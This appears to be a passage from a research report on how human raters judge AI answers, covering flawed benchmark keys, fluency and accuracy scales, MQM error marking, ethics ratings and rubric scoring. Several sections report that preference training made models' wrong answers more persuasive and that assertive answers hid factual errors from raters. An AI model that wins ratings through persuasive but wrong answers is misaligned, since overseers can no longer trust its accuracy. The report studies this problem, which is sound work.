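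Hurried review is only part of the explanation. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, if no more than one got it right), and this rule raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 190 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 flawed ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The flawed share therefore grows from 5% to about 21% before review begins. A developer that asks its expert raters to collect questions that a new checkpoint fails will get the same effect.

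Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three-quarters of the exam, but not all of them were shown to be wrong. Some of the revised questions had a defect only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the team lacked the knowledge to settle some of the uncertain ones.

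One corrected question was about a technique in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer had been "less than 1", because computer hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, and a model that gave that answer had been marked wrong. On the text questions whose wording or answer was corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Across all the text questions, most models gained between seven and ten points.

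Those gains may be a little too high. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question and compared the results with the official answer, so the experts who made the final decisions could have leaned towards the models' answers. The team also works for Alibaba, which makes two of the models tested, although the one with published before-and-after scores gained no more than its competitors. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, apparently also accepts that the exam needed repair. In October 2026 it replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

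FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, had the same trouble, even though right and wrong should be clearest in mathematics. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, another mathematician had reviewed each problem blind. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The group corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

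### Time, sources, second opinions and AI

Giving raters more time is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In Wen's reading task, groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit supplied the right answers, so people could answer the questions. But the physicians in HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and still fell well short of the full score. More time lets raters finish reading and check their work, but it helps less when they don't know what is missing. It is also expensive, as GDPval showed.

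Access to the original source seems to help raters recognize a correct answer that differs from the reference. The WMT contest's crowd workers for Chinese into English saw a reference translation in English instead of the Chinese text. Without the original, a rater may mark down a correct translation because it doesn't match the reference. Similarly, a physician should be better able to judge a model's reply by checking the patient's record or the cited trial than by comparing the reply with a reference answer. But many of Wen's raters were fooled even though they had the passage, so a source is of limited use to someone without time to read it.

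A second specialist can correct the first in either direction. In the review of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 25% of the questions would have counted as disputed if one dissenting expert were enough. After several reviewers and the question's author had given their views, the figure was 18%. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. A lone rater who didn't know of it would have marked a correct answer wrong. Still, FrontierMath's problems had also gone through peer review. A second opinion presumably helps more when the second person works out the answer independently than when they read the first person's solution and find it plausible.

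Some of the strongest evidence now supports using AI to help check experts' work. An earlier human check of 35 FrontierMath problems had found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole collection. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, and people reviewed them before it published the corrections in June. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the exam's questions or answers. An expert's work is therefore worth checking when a strong model confidently contradicts it.

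Wen's experiment is a reason not to go further and base the rating on the model's argument. An AI assistant is safest when it points the rater to something checkable, such as a line in a record or a step in a proof, and the rater then checks it. The assistant should also come from a different model family than the model under evaluation, since a model from the same family may share its mistakes or prefer its answers. That is difficult when a developer's new checkpoint is stronger than any model on the market, because the only equally capable assistant may be the checkpoint itself.

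## How raters are told to judge fluency and accuracy

Even well-qualified raters with plenty of time need to be told what to judge. Fluency and accuracy are two of the most common qualities they judge. Fluency is how well a text reads, including its grammar, word choice and how easily one sentence follows another. Accuracy is whether the text is true or, if the model was working from a document, whether it is faithful to that document.

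Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. A model might answer, "Pasta takes longer at high altitude because water boils at a higher temperature there." This is fluent but wrong, because water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. Another answer might be, "In mountain the water boil at more low temperature, so pasta it need more time." This is clumsy but correct. A rater who is asked only which answer is better must decide how to weigh the factual error against the bad grammar, and the developer never learns what the rater decided.

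A faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats its mistakes, so a summary can be faithful without being true. A sentence can also sound plausible but misstate its source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians checked summaries of simulated patient records. One AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and the repeat blood test had not been done yet. A diabetes specialist could easily have accepted that sentence without checking the record.

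### Describing the points on a scale

The simplest instruction is to give a number. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a fluency scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means the text flows naturally and is easy to follow, and 0 means it is choppy, awkward or hard to understand. The scale doesn't describe the scores in between, so raters must decide for themselves what a 2 or a 4 means.

An anchored scale reduces this problem by describing the points in between. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example for every point from 0 to 4. Its instructions were written for an automated grader but would suit a person just as well. "He go store yesterday buy milk not have" is a 1, and "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" is a 2. Grammatical text that doesn't quite sound like a native speaker's gets a 3.

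Good instructions also list what to ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), whose instructions are again for an automated grader, tells it not to lower fluency scores for false claims or treat technical language as a defect merely because it is hard to understand. Experts may find this unnatural, since a cardiologist who reads a smoothly written falsehood about heart failure has to give it full marks for fluency and mark it down only for accuracy.

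Some scales combine fluency and accuracy in a single score. On the 0–6 scale that Freitag and colleagues gave to both translators and crowd workers, a 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 means most of the meaning and a few grammar mistakes, and a 2 means that significant parts of the meaning are missing and the text is hard to follow. A fluent translation that reverses the meaning of a key clause has no obvious place on this scale.

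Fluency scores have also become less informative, at least in English. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), raters checked text from four models and found fluency errors in only about 1% of it. Today's models are far better, so a fluency score would rarely distinguish two checkpoints in English, though it may still do so in languages with less training text.

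### Marking errors instead of choosing a number

Translators often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. One group of professionals used it to mark errors in the WMT translations for Freitag and colleagues. They highlighted the faulty words, then chose a category and a severity. The main categories were accuracy (for example, mistranslations, omissions and additions), fluency, terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats.

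An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, and minor if the reader would notice it but not be misled. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. Raters can also mark a matter of taste as neutral, which adds nothing. A passage so garbled that raters can't separate its errors gets 25 points, the worst possible score.

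Take an invented example from a medicine leaflet. The German original tells patients to take two tablets a day after food and to drink a glass of water with them. The translation reads: "Take two tablets daily before meals. Drink to it a glass of water". A rater might mark it like this:

| Sentence | Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "before" instead of "after" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
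| 2 | "Drink to it" is awkward | Style | Minor | 1 |
| 2 | Missing full stop | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |

The first sentence scores 5 and the second 1.1, for an average of 3.05. Suppose another system produces "Take daily two tablets after the food. Drink to it a glass of water." Its three awkward phrases each count as a minor error, so its sentences score 2 and 1, for an average of 1.5. Lower scores are better, so this translation ranks above the first because its instructions are correct, even though its wording is clumsy.

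That result depends on the weights. If a major error counted for only 1 point, the translation with the dangerous mistake would average 1.05 and win. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't mean that a mistranslation is five times as bad as an awkward phrase. According to *Preliminary Stage*, MQM by default also has a critical level above major, worth 25 points. Freitag's team dropped it for news translation because the line between major and critical seemed too subjective. A developer testing medical translations would probably want to restore it. Readers should also check whether a higher score is better or worse, because W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines a quality score in which higher is better and the maximum is usually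 100.

Developers can also use the marks to see where a system falls short. For Chinese into English, the best machine system lost 3.71 points per segment to accuracy errors and 1.31 to fluency errors. The better of the two human translations lost 2.52 and 0.91. About three-quarters of the gap between them was in accuracy, so a developer who wanted to close it would start there.

The scheme is slow, however, and the guidance that Freitag's team followed recommends half-hour sessions. The team estimated that a reliable ranking needed about 950 ratings per system for English into German and 3,720 for Chinese into English. Marking an error also takes more effort than leaving a sentence alone, so tired raters may report too few errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency of this kind among people correcting an AI system's labels. People with more negative attitudes to AI made more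 corrections, including more unnecessary ones.

Error marking also works outside translation. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 visit notes drafted by an AI system that listened to the appointments. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if nobody corrected it. In medicine, potential harm seems a better measure of an error's severity than whether it might confuse the reader.

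When raters judge a chatbot's answer to an open question, the instructions must also say how much they should look up. Translators have the original text, and a physician can usually remember the appointment, but these raters often have neither.

### Project Lily and Google's 2023 guidelines

Most instructions for rating chatbot answers are secret, but leaked guides show how OpenAI organises some of this work. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that the company hired hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. Because the conversations came from a released product, the guides are not direct evidence of how OpenAI instructs raters of unreleased checkpoints.

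The summary is useful because an answer can be true without addressing the user's problem. For example, someone who asks why their pasta is taking so long may live at sea level and have forgotten to turn up the heat. A correct explanation of altitude would not help them. If two contractors disagree about an answer, comparing their summaries could also show whether they disagree about the answer or about what the question means.

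One of the guides describes an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Each part is reasonable, but a contractor who gives a single rating for all three still has to weigh accuracy against style, as with the two pasta answers. The written critique is more useful here, because the contractor can use it to explain whether accuracy or style was at fault.

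Google's guidelines for its Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, were more explicit about checking facts. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that contractors were to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a "quick web search". To judge helpfulness, they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check". Some tasks had a three-minute deadline, and contractors were not told where the answers came from. They said the AI work began in January 2023, months before Google opened Bard to 180 countries in May, so some of it may have concerned unreleased versions.

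In one example from the guidelines, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, an error they called minor in the context of the question. That is reasonable for a rating of helpfulness, since few people asking that question need the date of one film. Google similarly replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Other contractors did compare answers with evidence. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task that gave them individual sentences from an answer, the sources for those sentences, and a warning that the sentences might misrepresent the sources.

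Ratings made without proper checking can mislead a developer who treats them as a measure of accuracy. Suppose that one checkpoint makes factual errors in 20 answers out of 100, and that raters recognise 10 of them from memory. It appears to be 90% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. A second checkpoint makes errors in 30 answers out of 100, but they are more plausible and raters notice only five, so it appears to be 95% accurate when it is really 70% accurate. Light checking therefore overstates the accuracy of both models, but more so for the one whose mistakes are harder to notice.

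Even raters who want to check accuracy may lack the time. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* quotes one rater: "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". GlobalLogic's raters had ten minutes for each task and later lost the right to skip questions outside their expertise, according to a Guardian report that Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

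### Why confident answers seem more accurate

A rater who can't check a claim has to judge it by other signs, and a confident tone is one of the most persuasive. Hosking and colleagues tested this with five models that are now very old. In instructions hidden from the raters, they told the models to answer some prompts cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others assertively, as if very knowledgeable. They gave no such instruction for the remaining answers. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do everyday tasks.

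Crowd workers then checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, more carefully. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

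The crowd workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. If the researchers' marks were right, the crowd caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers and about a tenth of those in assertive ones. These proportions are rough because the researchers checked only a sample. They also acknowledged that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

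Pay probably explains some of the errors the crowd missed. Workers received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. That isn't long enough to look up many facts, whatever the instructions are. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with specialists and current models.

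In a newer study, Wen and colleagues found that training made a model's wrong answers more persuasive. They trained one version of the model on ordinary users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Raters accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it. They also became more confident in these mistaken judgements.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read notes on ableist language, some written by a human and some by an AI system. When they judged the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally. Overall, though, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes and 23.4% the human's, apparently because of style and structure. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's site for comparing chatbots, says that the effect of style is hard to separate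 from genuine preference and that a faster reply may seem more reliable. Organisers can at least remove the effect of speed by showing raters saved answers instead of live ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between AI answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources made an answer 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while an increase of one standard deviation in the total number of citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win. This suggests that the raters weren't misled by how scholarly a long list of citations can look. But the analysis doesn't show whether they opened the sources, or whether the citations supported the claims. Hou and colleagues recommend that organisers give experts clear criteria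 for judging citations instead of leaving each to decide what a good one is.

### Separating the judgements

Hosking and colleagues told their raters to judge each kind of error separately, and tested whether they could by including some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors. This is a halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as a correlation among a rater's scores beyond what real differences in quality explain.

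Besides asking raters to resist this, organisers can collect each judgement in a separate pass, preferably from different people. In the fluency pass, they can show the rater the answer without the prompt, as in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, so that the rater doesn't mark it down for missing the point. If one person makes all the judgements, the order matters. Hosking's raters gave overall scores that tracked specific errors more closely if they had just checked for those errors, so an organiser who cares about accuracy should put the fact-checking first.

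Whoever checks accuracy in a separate pass still reads the same confident prose. Claim-by-claim checking deals with this more directly. The rater, or someone else, splits the answer into separate statements and checks each against a source. The sentence about the diabetes medication contains a true claim, that the clinician increased the dose, and a false one, that the reason was worsening control. A rater who found the dose increase in the record might pass the whole sentence, but would have to check the reason too if it were listed as a separate claim.

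Checking each claim separately takes longer and can't reveal what an answer leaves out. Every claim in the tax reply to Anna was correct, so this method would not have caught the missing deadline. The results can also mislead if all claims count equally, because an answer with nine correct background facts and one wrong dose would score 90% for accuracy. The form needs severity levels, as in MQM, or weighted criteria.

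Raters will still be unable to judge some claims, and the form should let them say so. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters with at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject compared pairs of answers and could choose either one, a tie, or "Both bad / cannot judge". They judged correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise equal. They also saw a reference answer, which makes judging much easier if the reference is right.

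It would be better to split that last option into "both bad", which means the model failed, and "cannot judge", which means the question needs a different rater. If many raters choose the combined option for questions about drug interactions, the developer won't know whether to fix the model or hire a pharmacist to rate the answers.

Raters also need a reason to admit that they don't know. Wen and colleagues wanted decisions in their programming task, so they deliberately discouraged raters from saying they were unsure. They paid $9 for a fully confident correct judgement, $1 for a fully confident wrong one, and $2 for saying "unsure". A rater with no idea whether the program worked would earn $5 on average by guessing and claiming to be certain. A vendor that pays by the task should therefore also pay for an honest "cannot judge", and check that raters don't use it to avoid hard work.

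## How raters are told to judge ethics

A fluent, accurate answer can still be one that the developer doesn't want its model to give. In the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces, a GlobalLogic worker says her tasks included prompts such as "when is corruption good?". She can't look up the right reply, and a form that only asks whether the model's reply is "ethical" or "safe" is little help. She could judge the reply by the developer's written policy, by whether it might hurt anyone, or by whether she finds it morally acceptable.

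Developers use the policy meaning when evaluating unreleased models. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) describes evaluations before and after launch that "assess alignment with established frameworks and policies". But a rater who has read the policy may still answer one of the other questions without noticing.

### One answer, three verdicts

In an invented case, a woman writes that her father, who has dementia and lives with her, has started spitting out his heart tablets, and asks how to hide them in his food. The model suggests a spoonful of yoghurt, but warns that crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver a whole day's dose at once and tells her to check each medicine with a pharmacist first.

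A developer's policy might forbid the model to help anyone give medicine to an adult without that adult's knowledge, presumably to prevent poisoning. A rater checking compliance has to fail an answer that gives such help, even if she thinks the rule is foolish in that case.

A physician asked about harm would probably pass the response, since the pharmacist should catch the dangerous tablets and going without heart medicine may be riskier than taking it in yoghurt. The physician might hesitate over who else could send the same message, because the model can't tell a worried daughter from someone drugging a relative for money.

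Raters asked whether the answer is morally acceptable may disagree even if they all accept everything the physician said about the risks. Some will think the father is still entitled to refuse and that tricking him is wrong, while others will think a good daughter would trick him.

If the form has only one box marked "unethical", the developer can't tell whether the raters disagreed about the father or about what the box meant. The three judgements need separate boxes, just as fluency and accuracy do.

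### Applying a rule or giving a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to apply one belief the organiser has written down and to set aside their own opinions. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own views, as in a survey.

To show the difference, the researchers had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They assigned the raters at random to three groups of 20:

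| Question | Guidance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% |

The detailed guidelines made people far more consistent. The group given the short definition agreed no more than the group giving personal views, and disagreed about mostly the same posts, so its members had apparently relied on their own opinions. A developer that gives raters only a sentence or two of the policy they are meant to apply may unknowingly be collecting their personal opinions instead.

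Prescriptive ratings can measure how often a model follows the policy. When raters disagree, the organiser knows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and can fix either. But raters who correctly apply a bad rule will also agree, so high agreement isn't evidence that the rule is good. Whoever writes the guidelines decides which belief to enforce, and may overlook people who had no part in writing them. Publishing the guidelines would at least let outsiders object to them.

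Guidelines also have gaps, which are easier to find by applying a rule to cases than by rereading it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a statement's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. For example, raters could disagree about whether the invented rule about hidden medicine covers a man who agreed to his tablets at breakfast and had forgotten by lunch, even though the rule seems clear when read on its own.

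Descriptive ratings can measure how acceptable an answer is to a group of people, and which answers divide them. The organiser must choose the group and recruit enough of its members. Röttger and colleagues think that a representative spread of views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item. Because there is no correct label to compare against, the organiser also can't easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless rating. If the organiser then reduces the ratings to a majority verdict, the result leaves out the minority views that so many raters were recruited to capture.

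### Google's rule on repeating slurs

A prescriptive score depends on the rule as well as the model. Rachael Sawyer, who rated Google's AI products at GlobalLogic, told the Guardian that the model had once been forbidden to use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, she said, it could repeat a slur that the user had typed but could not introduce one. In April GlobalLogic gave the raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. Under these, in essence, repeating hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies no longer counted as a safety violation if the model hadn't generated the content.

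Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added a clause to its rules for generative AI allowing exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, as in education or art. Google and Sawyer could both be right if the hate speech policy stayed the same but the instructions for applying it changed.

Suppose raters check 1,000 saved answers and find slurs in 40, including 30 that repeat the user's own word. The old instructions count all 40 as violations and the new ones count only 10, so the violation rate falls from 4% to 1%. A chart of violations over time would show a large improvement, even though the answers are the same. Anyone hurt by reading the slurs would be hurt just as much, so harm ratings should hardly change.

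There are good reasons to let a model repeat some of the offensive language in a user's prompt. Someone who pastes in an abusive message and wants help reporting it is poorly served by a model that can't quote it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an ambiguous rule, a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't settle whether quoting it for educational purposes is a violation. But raters may lack the context to tell a useful quotation from a gratuitous one, and the new guidelines, as the Guardian described them, based the judgment on who had produced the words rather than why the model repeated them.

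A developer that changes a rule between two checkpoints should have raters apply the new rule to saved answers from the older checkpoint, and compare only scores given under the new rule. The Guardian's report doesn't show whether Google did this for any unreleased version.

### DICES and raters' backgrounds

If ethics ratings partly reflect raters' own views, it matters who the raters are. The best-known test of this is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset that Google researchers and academics built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. It is research data and does not record a release decision.

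The more carefully balanced part has 350 conversations of up to five turns. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later removed 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Each of the remaining 104 rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, whereas most projects use three to five raters. A larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, each of whom saw only some of the conversations.

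Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The overall label mixes different meanings of ethics, because a reply could be rated "unsafe" for promoting a brand or for inciting hatred.

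Google's trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the majority label of the ordinary raters in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse was true. The researchers had chosen difficult conversations, so everyday ones would presumably produce less disagreement.

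A companion analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), examined whether the backgrounds of about 250 raters affected their judgments. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. Compared with White raters, South Asian women were substantially less likely to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. Only 24 raters, men and women together, were classed as Asian but not South Asian, so the finding about East Asian women depends on very few people.

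### Later work on the same question

Some of the disagreement in DICES comes from misread or unclear instructions rather than differences in values. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each rater's labels to infer the rules that person was following. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

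The researchers also found disagreements between groups that look more like real differences of opinion. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with less education tended to call it safe.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured how much particular groups of raters account for polarised ratings, using the DICES questions about bias. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, and zero means a group doesn't meaningfully disagree with the rest. The largest value in the 350 DICES conversations was 0.066, for Asian raters, compared with 0.207 for Black raters in a collection of social media comments. The effects in DICES were real but small, possibly because the chatbot's developers had already trained it to avoid the most divisive language.

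In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI model, most of them borderline, for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Ethnicity was not a significant predictor on its own, but people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that a rater's attitude to the specific item may explain more than broad demographic categories. An organiser could therefore learn more by asking raters about relevant experience than by filling quotas for age and gender.

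*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the DICES approach to AI-generated images, with 637 raters spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability fell to 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, so part of the gap depended on the wording of the question. Small average differences like these can still hide large ones on a few images.

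The researchers then simulated panels of five raters. Panels made up of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Those images were about 6% of the 450 in the bias category, and the researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided earlier raters. Even so, a developer with a homogeneous panel could get nearly the right average while missing a whole set of complaints.

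Raters trained in Google's safety policies also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters flagged. In DICES the experts had been stricter than the other raters, so training in a policy doesn't reliably make people either more or less cautious. Automated graders can also match a pool of raters overall but not a particular group within it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checked whether language models could stand in for the DICES raters. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool, but three of those four failed when tested against only the Latinx raters.

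### What counts as expertise in ethics

The argument for using specialists is that many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. A physician knows which heart tablets are dangerous to crush, what is likely to happen to a man who stops taking them, and what the profession requires when a patient can no longer decide. A lay rater who learned all this might change her mind about the daughter's request.

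Specialists who share this knowledge still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four released models, after practising with the rubric together for 90 minutes. The psychiatrists differed most over whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. Of the answers that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5 on this, another scored 96% as 2. The stricter psychiatrist wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

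A more precise criterion, such as "states that it is an AI", would have made these two scores match, but it would not have settled whether every answer to a distressed person should include that statement, which is what the psychiatrists disagreed about. Three people can't represent psychiatry, but their disagreement shows that certification and a shared rubric don't guarantee shared values. Specialists may also favour their profession's habits, such as referring people to a professional.

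Ethicists are trained to work on the questions that remain once the facts are agreed. They can separate the father's interests from his right to refuse, notice when a policy treats similar cases differently, and explain a verdict well enough for others to challenge it. But they have no agreed body of results comparable to a table of drug interactions. An ethicist who puts autonomy first and one who puts welfare first could both reason without error and reach opposite conclusions about the tablets, so a developer's choice of ethicists may in effect determine the answers it gets. There is little evidence on how ethicists rate chatbots.

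A representative sample of the public has a different claim to judge, because these are the people who will use the model or live with its effects, and no credential entitles a psychiatrist or a philosopher to decide for them what is acceptable. But a majority can be wrong, and the simulated panels suggest that it can outvote the people an answer would hurt. The public also has no special knowledge of tablets. A developer with users all over the world must also decide which public to sample, because an American panel can't represent people in India.

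It seems best to ask each group the question it can answer. Trained raters can check whether answers follow the policy, physicians can estimate harm, and a large, varied sample of the public can show what people find acceptable. Ethicists are probably more useful for criticising the policy than for scoring thousands of answers under it. But somebody at the company still has to decide whether the model should help the daughter if the physicians see little danger in the yoghurt and a third of the public objects to the deception.

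## How a rubric is written and turned into a score

If the developer decides that its model should help the daughter who wants to hide her father's heart tablets in his food, raters still need to know what a good reply to her contains. An expert can describe this in a rubric before anyone grades.

The best public evidence on how experts do this comes from benchmarks of released models.

### Drafting and testing the criteria

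An expert usually starts from a single prompt and lists what a good reply should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. A physician's first attempt for the daughter might be "explains how to give the tablets safely and what else she could try". Graders could disagree about a reply that does only one of these, so the physician splits the criterion until each part can be answered yes or no. One criterion is whether the reply warns about crushing slow-release tablets, another is whether it suggests asking the doctor about a liquid version, and a third is whether it suggests a little soft food. Each gets positive points according to its importance. A serious mistake, such as telling her to give a double dose after he spits one out, gets negative points.

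It helps if the expert writes the rubric before seeing any replies. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write criteria from the request alone, so that they couldn't tailor the list to a reply they liked. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only what both supported. The writers also had to cover needs that the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

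Review can change a criterion a great deal. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three people worked in turn on the rubric for each of 101 requests for research reports. For a request about whether social media has been good or bad for society, the first draft of one criterion was "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?", worth 1 point. The second expert required "a few key areas" and raised the value to 5 points. The third required at least five areas and listed examples, such as mental health and the economy. The final version leaves a grader much less to interpret, but it is more arbitrary, since an excellent report on four areas would fail it.

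The whole project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. Experts can save time by writing one rubric for a whole type of task. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rubric for summaries of legal cases took more than ten hours to create but was then used for 100 cases. A shared rubric can require a summary to give the remedy that the plaintiff sought, but it can't specify the remedy, so the grader also needs a reference summary for each case.

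The physician then tries the rubric on sample replies. If a reply suggests a skin patch, graders may disagree about whether it meets the criterion on a liquid version, so the physician can reword the criterion as "another form, such as a liquid or a patch". Sharma and colleagues found that short examples like these raised agreement between human and automated graders by one to three points on a 100-point scale.

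*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, adds a quick check. It grades an empty answer against every criterion, and each result must be "not met". The criterion "does not tell her to double the dose" would fail this check, because an empty answer meets it. This is a good reason to write mistakes as negative criteria instead of rewarding their absence.

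### From points to a percentage

The best-known scoring scheme comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of replies to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians, according to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that the reply triggers and divides by the maximum positive points. A negative result counts as zero:

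score = max(0, points triggered ÷ maximum positive points)

Suppose a reply to the daughter warns her about slow-release tablets and suggests yoghurt, but also tells her to give two tablets next time if her father spits one out:

| Criterion | Worth | Triggered? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver the whole dose at once | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Suggests asking about another form, such as a liquid or a patch | +5 | No | 0 |
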